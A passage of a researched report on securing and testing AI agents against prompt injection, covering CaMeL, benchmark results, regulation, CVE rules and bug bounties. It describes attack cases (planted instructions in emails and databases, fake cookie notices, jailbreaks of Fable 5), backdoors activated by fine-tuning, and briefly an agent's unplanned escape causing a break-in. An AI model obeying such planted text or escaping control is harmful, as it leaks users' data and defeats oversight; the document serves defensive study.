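CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies the same idea to assistants with many tools. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to split an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL works.

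Suppose a claims handler types, "Find the garage's email address in the latest message on this claim and send it the inspection report." CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the handler's request, but not the message from the garage. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the message, extracts an address and sends the report.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the message in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
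3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source. Because it came from an outside email, it counts as untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a written policy. If the policy allows reports to go only to trusted addresses and this one is unknown, it asks the handler to approve the message.

If the message also contains an instruction to forward every claim file, the privileged model never reads the instruction, and the quarantined model cannot carry it out. An attacker could still get the quarantined model to return her own address instead of the garage's. Willison's original design had this gap, which CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to close.

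CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add an action to the program. The text can still affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter runs, and it can supply false values, which only the policies restrict. The guarantee doesn't depend on how often the quarantined model follows hidden instructions, so CaMeL is good evidence that a system can be secure even when one of its parts is weak.

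The test results mostly agree. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports the original figures from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The benchmark counted two others as successes, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains both. In one, a document directed a payment, a type of attack that CaMeL's designers had excluded from the threat model. The other was a scoring error. The agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and this triggered the benchmark's check for a successful attack.

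### What the protection costs

In the original test, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Later tests suggest that CaMeL often reduces task completion by much more.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks that require several agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Stronger models probably lose less because they are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. The team also had to add descriptions of exactly what each tool returns, because the planner can't look at a result and adjust.

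*SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and ran the full AgentDojo benchmark. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. In *CapLite* (2026), 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which used 93,700 tokens per task compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. Both papers promote rival designs, so the researchers had little reason to get the best results from CaMeL. But *AutoDojo* (2026), which presents a method of generating attacks, also found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of five models.

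The insurer might accept these costs for sending medical reports and not for answering questions about office hours.

### What CaMeL leaves open

The guarantee depends on the interpreter being built correctly. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1 percent of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0 percent against CaMeL without its policies. Turning the policies on reduced this only to 23.1 percent, because the code lost the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response. This was a fault in ordinary software, so no test of either model would have found it. A stricter mode stopped every attack.

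Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Cautious policies produce more requests for approval, which the handler may stop reading. CaMeL's designers acknowledge both problems and showed that an attacker can sometimes infer private data from side effects, such as whether a program stops with an error.

Harmful text is outside CaMeL's scope. If a planted sentence makes the quarantined model write a misleading summary of a claim, the interpreter will display the summary, and the handler may act on it. CaMeL also treats the user's first message as trusted, although *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that attackers can trick employees into pasting in hostile text.

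This is awkward for the insurer because much of its assistant's work starts with an email from a stranger rather than a request from a handler. For common cases, the developers could write a fixed program, such as one that finds the claim number, looks up the claim's status and replies to the address on record. But if a claimant asks for something unusual, either the untrusted email has to influence the plan or a person has to take over. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem for these designs is how to handle tasks in which outside text must lead to an action.

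An attacker can also exploit the choices already in a plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. The plan allowed for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as one could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site while following its plan correctly.

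Narisetty and colleagues add that researchers have mostly tested these designs against fixed sets of attacks. They tried an adapted attack on Progent, a related defence that checks each tool call against rules. Progent cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent, and the adapted attack did no better, at 2.6 percent. The result is mildly encouraging, but they tried only one handmade attack, on a weak model.

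### Decisions that still need a model

In the position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (March 2026), Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues argue that fixed plans and rules are too rigid for many real tasks. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch sales figures from a billing service that has moved. The first step of the plan fails, and an agent that can't change its plan will fail every time. They note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so results on that benchmark probably make rigid designs look more useful than they are.

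Their criticism of one of CaMeL's payment rules is more relevant to the insurer. The rule requires the recipient to come from the user's request. If a handler asked the assistant to pay the invoice in a garage's email, the rule would block a legitimate payment, because the garage's details come from the email. But if the handler named the garage and left the assistant to find the amount, a planted figure could inflate the payment, because the rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from.

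Whether a payment or a change of plan makes sense depends on what the user meant, which ordinary code can't easily judge. Xiang and colleagues would therefore give some of these decisions to a model, but restrict what it sees and can decide. The model might receive a short structured record with the handler's task, the proposed payment and the source of each value, instead of the garage's email. It could only approve or reject the proposal, and unclear cases would go to a person.

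They accept that this gives up any absolute guarantee and aim instead to make attacks difficult and expensive. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains the weakness of such a compromise: if a monitor correctly denies access 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1 percent. The second row of the table above shows the effect on the insurer. If the main model obeys 20 percent of hidden instructions and the judging model wrongly approves 1 percent of the resulting messages, 10,000 attacks produce about 20 leaks. A skilled attacker could succeed more often by studying which records the judge approves.

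In such a design, the tests of the model and the application depend on each other. Application testers have to show that raw text from an email never reaches the judge, and model testers have to measure how often the judge approves a bad change when it sees only the structured record. A general jailbreak score would be a poor substitute for that measurement, because the judge has a much narrower job. Xiang and colleagues didn't build or test the design, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

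### Three protected agents that leak together

EchoLeak does not prove that sound parts can form an insecure whole, because some of the parts involved were faulty by themselves. The link filter, for instance, failed to recognise a link. Peters-Gill and colleagues provide a cleaner example.

The researchers built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies configured. One agent could query a database of job applicants, another could send email and Slack messages, and an orchestrator gave instructions to both. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. In the database, the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

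The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as data and ignored its instruction. But the orchestrator then put the summary, which included the planted text, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusts the orchestrator's requests as it would a user's, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the program. Each agent kept to a plan based on the request it received, but the system leaked the data.

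A fixed list of permitted addresses would have blocked that email, but a policy that allows any address in the user's request probably would not have, because the attacker's address reached the messaging agent in what looked like a trusted request.

The team then ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without protection and 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent. No attack succeeded after the team changed the link between agents so that instructions and outside data travelled separately. Protecting the agents individually removed nearly all the risk in this benchmark but left the fault in the link. With three of the five models, no attack succeeded against the individually protected agents, so even a large test of the whole system could have missed the fault. Tracing where each agent's text came from would find it more reliably.

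Other faults of this kind come from combined permissions. If a user installs one add-on skill that lets an agent only read files and another that lets it only contact the internet, the two together create a possible route for stealing data. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, examined 1,520 such skills, of which 651 individually passed a check for dangerous combinations of abilities. An automated scan of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills flagged 22.25 percent.

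Most of these flags were false alarms. When people reviewed a sample, they confirmed about 18 percent of the flagged risks, which would put the share of risky pairs nearer 4 percent. Whether an agent used the risky abilities depended mostly on its model. In one set of tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the harmful sequence in all 39 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Models were most willing to comply when no skills were installed, so the study shows that risky combinations are available but not that installing them makes an agent misbehave.

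Results for the parts can hold for the whole system if its designers plan for this. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) prove that designers can divide a system's objectives into separate requirements, meet them with separate modules and combine the results. But the proof requires a precise definition of acceptable output, and they concede that no algorithm can define what is correct or useful for general-purpose AI. The insurer could perhaps define "no claim file goes to an address not recorded in it", but not "every reply is helpful".

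### One model, several results

A developer's test results for a model may not apply to the insurer's copy, because fine-tuning, tools and filters can change the results.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 14,624 ordinary questions and answers, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning substantially increased harmful compliance in every case. In the most extreme example, two copies that differed only in their random seed complied with 73 and 82 percent of the requests. Testing one copy therefore gives only a rough estimate of how another will behave.

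Compliance rose far less when a model trained on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that unfamiliar material causes most of the change. The insurer's old letters would be unfamiliar to its model. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made the UltraMedical models safer and three other model families less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that different benchmarks and judges can lead to different conclusions about the same fine-tuning. These studies all concern harmful requests, so the insurer would have to measure separately whether its fine-tuning made the model more likely to obey instructions hidden in email.

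*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025; not the paper on compressed models with the same title) compared a model by itself with the same model inside an agent that uses tools. The researchers attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with 38 harmful goals that it refused when asked directly. The model complied with reworded requests for 15 of them (39 percent). The researchers then inserted the 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the work of a sales-analysis agent. Between 13 and 87 percent of the prompts still worked, depending on where they were inserted.

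Some attack goals that had failed against the model alone succeeded inside the agent. However, the attackers had 29 places to try and five rounds of rewording instead of four, which weakens this evidence. The wide range of results is more convincing because it shows that the same prompt can work at one step of a task and fail at another. The effect of the agent's software can also depend on the model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that the software substantially reduced attacks on weakly aligned models but did little for strongly aligned ones.

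Filters can make a system look much more secure than it is. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to 0.0 percent on every model, but the models also completed considerably fewer tasks. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded in some cases where the fixed set had failed. With no defence, only 0.3 percent of the fixed attacks succeeded against one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the filter could hardly improve its score. If the insurer tested that model and filter together using the fixed attacks, it would learn almost nothing about the filter from a pass.

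### Why testing piece by piece works less well for AI

Software engineers usually manage complexity by testing each unit separately, then testing how the units work together. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a future standard, describes three levels of complexity that make this harder for AI, with problems at each level passing up to the next.

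The lowest level is the individual component, such as a model too complex to analyse or training data too extensive to review.

The middle level is the stack of components. A tester of ordinary software can usually list what one unit will pass to the next, but a model's behaviour is hard to predict, and so is its effect on the software built on it. The supply chain makes prediction harder still, because the model's developer doesn't know how the insurer will use the model.

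The highest level is interaction among components and people. In many AI systems, the parts influence one another in several directions, so there is no neat order in which to test them. A handler who learns to trust the assistant may stop checking its drafts, which changes the system's security even though the software is the same. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten on/off settings give 1,024 configurations, far more than the insurer could test thoroughly.

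NIST concludes that testers often have to adapt methods that rely on dividing a system into parts. CaMeL suggests one way to do this, which is to restrict what passes between the parts so that they are easier to test separately. If the quarantined model can return only an email address, testers can try every kind of address on the next component without having to predict which one the model will return.

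### What to retest after a change

A test result remains useful until something it depended on changes. The insurer doesn't have to repeat every test after every update, but it needs to know which results each change affects.

| Change | What to retest | Earlier results that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning, even on the same letters | The model's response to hidden instructions, then hostile emails through the whole assistant | Forged requests sent directly to the sending software |
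| A new base model | The same, plus ordinary tasks | Forged requests, if the rules and software are unchanged |
| A new tool, data source or permission | Forged requests that use it, and hostile emails that try to reach it | Tests of the model alone, as a rough guide |
| A different or looser filter | Attacks adapted to the new filter, with the filter on and off | Tests of the model alone, and forged requests |
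| New rules, or new software to enforce them | Forged requests, and whether labels survive every step | Tests of the model alone |
| Another agent | Whether outside text can reach either agent as an instruction | Each agent's own results, but only for that agent |
| A model that judges exceptions | Its errors on that job, and whether raw outside text can reach it | Tests of rules that it can't override |

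Fine-tuning that looks harmless can activate a fault that earlier tests missed. In *All-in-One* (2026), training on ordinary encyclopedia text activated a planted backdoor within 100 steps, while training on programming examples mostly did not. The insurer should therefore run its tests after the last round of training.

NIST also describes evaluation results as time-bound, because a system's surroundings can change even if the system doesn't. Even if the insurer doesn't change its assistant for a year, it should repeat the email test with newly developed attacks.

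## Who can examine each layer, and who must

The insurer can retest its assistant after every change, but it can't read the web pages its base model was trained on. A tester may not have access to the part most worth testing, and the people who do may have no duty to test it.

### What each party can see and repair

The table shows what four kinds of tester can normally examine.

| Tester | Training data | Training code | Weights | Application | What they can repair |
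|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Its own, though it is too much to read | Yes | Yes | Only its own products | The model, but not copies that others have downloaded |
| Insurer | Its own letters | Its own fine-tuning code | Only if the model is open-weight | Yes | The application and its own fine-tuning |
| Outside researcher | Whatever the developer publishes | Whatever the developer publishes | Only if the model is open-weight | The public interface | Nothing, but they can report faults |
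| Government evaluator | Seldom, without legal powers | Seldom, without legal powers | If open-weight, or by agreement | Often, sometimes with safeguards off | Nothing directly, though some can order changes |

No party in the table can examine every layer. Suppose the insurer notices that its assistant approves every claim from one garage. It can search its own letters for the cause. If it finds nothing there, the next place to look is the pretraining data, which only the original developer can search. But the developer doesn't know what to search for until the insurer sends the suspicious claims, and these may contain medical details that the insurer can't easily share.

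Outside researchers depend on the terms developers offer. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free access to a system that matches the company's latest model and live filters. This makes the testing conditions realistic, but participants get no weights or training data and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

European regulators have more power to demand access. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities checking a high-risk system can see its documentation and the data used to develop it. They can demand source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can run its own evaluations and request access to the models through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Amendments in 2026 expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to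 Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Systems under Article 15, models under Article 55

The AI Act has separate security duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The provider, usually the company that builds the system or sells it under its own name, must make it resilient to outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must also deal with data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance.

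Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. The developer must evaluate the model, run and document adversarial tests, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

The two articles cover different harms. Most attacks on the insurer's assistant would fit Article 15's description. Article 55's adversarial tests are supposed to find systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models lists four: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. A developer could probably test for all four without checking whether its model follows instructions hidden in a claims email.

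Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley, a law firm, reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

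The insurer may not have to comply with either article. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses risk or sets prices for people's life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention answering claims email. Fine-tuning is also unlikely to make the insurer responsible for the general-purpose model. Commission guidelines suggest that a company becomes responsible when its changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and fine-tuning on a few years of letters would use far less.

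Other EU law does require some testing of the application. The Digital Operational Resilience Act covers most insurers and requires yearly tests of software that supports critical or important functions. The tests it lists include penetration tests and source code reviews. An insurer might satisfy a conventional auditor with these tests and still not know what a hostile email could do to its assistant.

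### Models that a developer keeps for itself

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. On a plain reading, the exemption includes work on a model that only the developer's researchers use.

The opposing argument relies on recital 97, a passage in the Act's introduction that helps with interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The recital treats a developer's own model as being on the market once the developer builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products might not qualify.

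The Article 2 exemption also doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase probably doesn't cover an agent's unplanned escape, such as the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The dispute matters because, as that incident shows, an agent can harm another company during a test, before anyone has sold or released anything. The text gives some support to both sides, so a security team would be unwise to assume that regulators have checked an internal model.

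### What the public summary of training data reveals

Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data, even if the weights are open. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, they give the approximate amount of data, name the large public data sets, and describe other sources, such as licensed, user and synthetic data, in general terms. They also list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can give a shorter list.

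The summary mainly helps people such as copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, and does little for security. The insurer might learn that its base model was trained on a certain forum, but not which pages the developer copied or when. The attack that Graf and colleagues simulated would involve comments on about 190,000 web pages, many of which could be on domains too small for the list. A developer with poisoned data could publish the same summary as one with clean data.

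### ETSI's three roles

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (European standard EN 304 223, 2025) assigns most of its duties to three groups: developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy and maintain it; and data custodians, who control permissions for the data and are responsible for its integrity.

One company can have several roles. AI News gives the example of a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model, which makes it both a developer and a system operator. The insurer does the same and is also a data custodian because it controls the claims archive.

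The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

| Role | Examples of requirements | Examples of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test every model, application and system before releasing it; publish hashes for shared model components | Share test findings with operators; check whether outputs reveal non-public training data |
| System operator | Test before deployment, with the developer's support; keep logs | Use independent testers; search the logs for signs of poisoning |
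| Data custodian | Check and clean data to which it has access; make sure the system's use suits the sensitivity of the data | None specific to this role |

Each party's duty to check data depends on its access to that data. The insurer must check its own letters but not the pretraining data. Developers must record how they obtained public training data, because ETSI expects them to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of each scraped page, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check these records to see whether it used the page. The EU's public summary usually wouldn't show this.

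The roles also help with faults that nobody can fully repair. A developer that can't resolve a threat must tell the system operators, so that they can include it in their own threat models. For example, the developer of the insurer's base model would have to warn the insurer that the model sometimes follows hidden instructions, and the insurer could then restrict what the assistant may send.

This division has weaknesses. If the insurer gave the contractor control over the integrity of the archive, he would count as a data custodian, and the person who altered the letters would share the duty to check them. The standard requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on released models they plan to use, but doesn't specify that they must test the compressed version. Unlike China's rules for sampling training data, the standard sets no minimum number of attempts or pass rate.

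The standard is not binding by itself. Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, expects it to influence regulators, audits and purchasing decisions, though his employer, HackerOne, sells the kind of testing the standard recommends. The standard is separate from prEN 18282, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for the AI Act.

### Which faults get a CVE number

Outside researchers have no duty to test anything, and what they look for depends partly on which faults will earn them money, credit or at least a reference number. The best-known of these numbers come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which listed EchoLeak.

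The current edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. It defines a vulnerability partly as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Organisations that assign CVE numbers, often the suppliers of the products, may not base an assignment decision solely on whether the technology is AI.

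A way around an inherently imperfect filter normally doesn't count as a vulnerability unless the filtering technique is fundamentally ineffective or its software has a specific flaw. This probably excludes many jailbreaks. A product that someone has modified to make it malicious may count, so backdoored models could qualify. Products that were never publicly available normally don't get numbers, so faults in internal models will rarely appear on the list.

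Another rule, which doesn't mention AI, could help decide whether a fault belongs to the model or the application. When products are vulnerable because they use a function of another product, each gets its own CVE number if there is a secure way to use that function. Otherwise, a single number covers them all. For prompt injection, the answer would depend on whether an application can safely use a model that sometimes obeys hidden instructions. CaMeL suggests that it can, at least for some tasks, so the numbers should usually go to the applications.

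The CVE programme's AI working group seems to take a similar view. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), the group thought most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, and it had drafted guidance covering prompt injection and faults in loading model files.

For example, CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. Its public record, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, classifies it as a failure to neutralise input used in a language model's prompt. The record also lists the affected versions of GitLab, so customers can check which version they have and update. It would be much less useful if it contained only a general warning that language models are open to prompt injection.

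Many cases are harder to classify. Zafran, a security company, points out that the fault could be in the weights, the retrieval software, the software that calls tools, the data or the hosting configuration. The same prompt can also produce different outputs on different runs, so a supplier may not be able to reproduce the problem or say which versions have it.

Suppliers also differ on whether to assign CVE numbers to faults in services they host. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns them to vulnerabilities in software that it distributes but not to faults on its servers, and it excludes jailbreaks. Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a number even though it fixed the fault on its own servers. A similar fault in ChatGPT probably wouldn't get one under OpenAI's policy. The insurer therefore can't compare the security of two hosted assistants by counting their CVE numbers.

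### What bug bounties pay for

Companies use bug bounties to pay outsiders for reporting faults. The scope rules of most of the main programmes distinguish between attacks that harm someone else and users getting forbidden text for themselves.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The bounty accepts attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but in July OpenAI (2026) offered $50,000 in a private programme for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards.

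Anthropic's main bounty covers only faults in its infrastructure and code, and jailbreak reports go to a separate email address. Its private model-safety programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic has also opened a programme for reports of jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking.

Google opened a bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards that vary by product tier, as Arghire reported in SecurityWeek. At launch it covered attacks that made a product take harmful actions or leak private data, but excluded jailbreaks and other content problems. Under Microsoft's 2025 terms for its Copilot bounty, a prompt injection qualified only if it affected the security of someone other than the attacker.

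| Company | Hidden instructions that harm another user | Jailbreak by the user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted if reliable | Private programmes only |
| Anthropic | The main bounty covers faults in code and infrastructure | Separate programmes for biological threats and hacking |
| Google (at launch, October 2025) | Accepted | Excluded |
| Microsoft (Copilot, 2025 terms) | Accepted | Excluded if only the attacker is affected |

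OpenAI's 50 percent threshold keeps its staff from investigating results that nobody can repeat, but it also excludes attacks that could do serious harm. An email that hijacks the insurer's assistant on 10 percent of attempts would not meet the threshold, but a stranger who sent it 50 times would very probably succeed.

A drawback of the private programmes is their secrecy. Anthropic's participants can't disclose even a resolved jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's permission. This keeps instructions for dangerous attacks from spreading, but a company using the same model with its own filters may not hear about a technique that would still work on its system.

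### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

A case from June 2026 supports treating jailbreaks like other vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that Amazon researchers allegedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

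Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and CAISI verified the result. This looks a lot like how software vulnerabilities are normally handled, with a report, a repair and an independent check. A fault serious enough to take a product off the market also seems serious enough to include in a vulnerability list.

CVE's definition may also be broad enough, since it includes conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. A ban on helping with cyberattacks could reasonably count as such a policy.

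But jailbreaks vary greatly in severity. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could do the work that had led to the export controls. When it restored access, the company proposed judging a jailbreak by four criteria: how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic is developing the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It is based on CVSS, the scoring system on which EchoLeak scored 9.3.

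NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues the opposite, comparing a model to a database behind a badly written website. An attacker may be able to extract data through the website even though the database works as designed, so the repair belongs in the website. Likewise, a jailbroken model is still calculating outputs from its weights in the normal way. NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the fault is specific enough to that model for a CVE number to help users repair it. It thinks the answers are almost always no, with a possible exception for weights that contain a planted backdoor.

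The comparison with a database works well for the insurer, which can restrict what a weak model does. It works less well for a developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests and advertises the result, because refusing is then part of the model's intended function. NVIDIA's question about specificity is also harder to answer than it looks. All models can be jailbroken, but CAISI found DeepSeek's model much easier to jailbreak than the US ones, so a warning about one model could help customers choose another.

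NVIDIA's argument about repairs is stronger. A customer can remove the GitLab flaw by updating the software, but blocking one jailbreak may not stop a reworded version. The insurer could do little with a list of thousands of individual prompts.

A reasonable compromise is to assign a CVE number when an attack crosses a boundary between people, for instance by sending a customer's file to a stranger, and to record serious jailbreaks separately with a severity score. But the score can't replace testing the application. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic's four criteria don't include what the model can reach.

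### Tests that nobody has to run

The pretraining data shows the clearest gap between who must deal with a problem and who can examine it. Article 15 may require the provider of a high-risk system to deal with poisoning, but that provider usually can't see the pretraining data. The model's developer can see it, but only has to publish a summary. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also test the model, but those tests could miss a backdoor. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. It doesn't guarantee access to the data, and it covers only high-risk systems.

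Similarly, none of these rules requires a developer to prove to its customers that the files they receive were produced with sound training code and random numbers that nobody had manipulated. The hashes that ETSI requires can't prove this either.

The developer tests the model it releases, but the insurer runs a fine-tuned and perhaps compressed copy. ETSI's standard calls for the insurer to test again, but the standard is voluntary. If the assistant isn't high-risk, the AI Act doesn't specifically require the insurer to check whether fine-tuning has made the model more likely to follow a stranger's instructions.

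The link between two companies' agents may also go untested. If a garage's agent sends requests to the insurer's assistant, each company may test its own product without checking whether an outsider's text becomes a trusted instruction as it passes between the two. Neither company can test the whole route without the other's permission.

The insurer could try to fill these gaps by contract. It might ask the garage for a joint test, or ask a model developer to search its training data whenever the insurer reports a suspicious trigger. A large bank might get such terms, but a small insurer probably wouldn't. An insurer that downloads an open-weight model may have no agreement with the developer beyond a licence that disclaims all warranties.

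## How industry, academia and government could agree on scope

If the garage does agree to a joint test, the two companies would still have to write down what it covers, with no agreed form to copy. At a workshop that CSET held in December 2024, people from universities, government and companies acknowledged that AI red teaming had no best practices. Most thought red teaming meant testing as an adversary would, but some specialists dispute even that.

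To agree on scope, industry, academia and government would need common names for the layers, a standard way to report what a test covered, and a minimum that testers should cover for each use.

The insurer has already run into inconsistent names, since two OWASP publications each divide an agent into four layers but share only one. In September 2026, the US government complicated the naming further by telling its agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies were still using the old name in early December. A supplier could therefore find one term in a federal contract and another in the law that governs it.

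A common form would save customers from working out what to ask each supplier. But without a required minimum of testing, a supplier could fill in the form truthfully after testing almost nothing.

### Why the three groups want different things

Companies care about cost, secrecy and flexibility. CSET found that most red-teaming exercises cover a single model in isolation, which it considers understandable because testers have limited time. Companies also have reasons not to publish how they test, since the details may reveal proprietary data or help attackers. In its comments on NIST's plans for a testing standard, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported voluntary, industry-led standards because they leave room for fast technical change. Such standards also let a company choose the scope in which its product looks best.

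Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues analysed 415 documents from 2013 to 2023, 323 of them academic papers, for the British government in *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*. Academics want experiments that others can repeat, and they mostly measured attacks in the laboratory, but with unrealistic threat models. About 60 percent of the papers on attacks assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and 25 percent assumed he could easily interfere with its training. Most used image recognition, where attacks are simple to generate. Companies, governments and standards bodies mostly published analysis and guidance without experiments.

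Academics have good reason to experiment on public photographs and a well-known classifier, because these will be the same next year, while the insurer's assistant is private and may change next week. The study also ends before most of the research on agents. Full knowledge of a model is a more realistic assumption now that anyone can download good models.

Governments need duties they can enforce, so they like thresholds. China's pass rates for samples of training data are easy to check, as is the EU's computing threshold for models with systemic risk. But neither is much help in finding out whether a stranger can get at a claim file. Governments and companies also test for different harms. CSET notes that organisations concerned with national security look mainly for harm to society as a whole, while commercial developers worry about things like false or banned output.

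Government can be secretive too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary tests. In September, the administration had reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

Participants from industry, academia and government at CSET's workshop wanted more transparency, so that outsiders could judge a red-teaming exercise and people could agree on good practice for common cases. Participants can easily support transparency at a workshop, but their employers' lawyers may not agree. Still, a form that disclosed test conditions but not the attacks would give each group much of what it wants.

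### NIST's zero drafts

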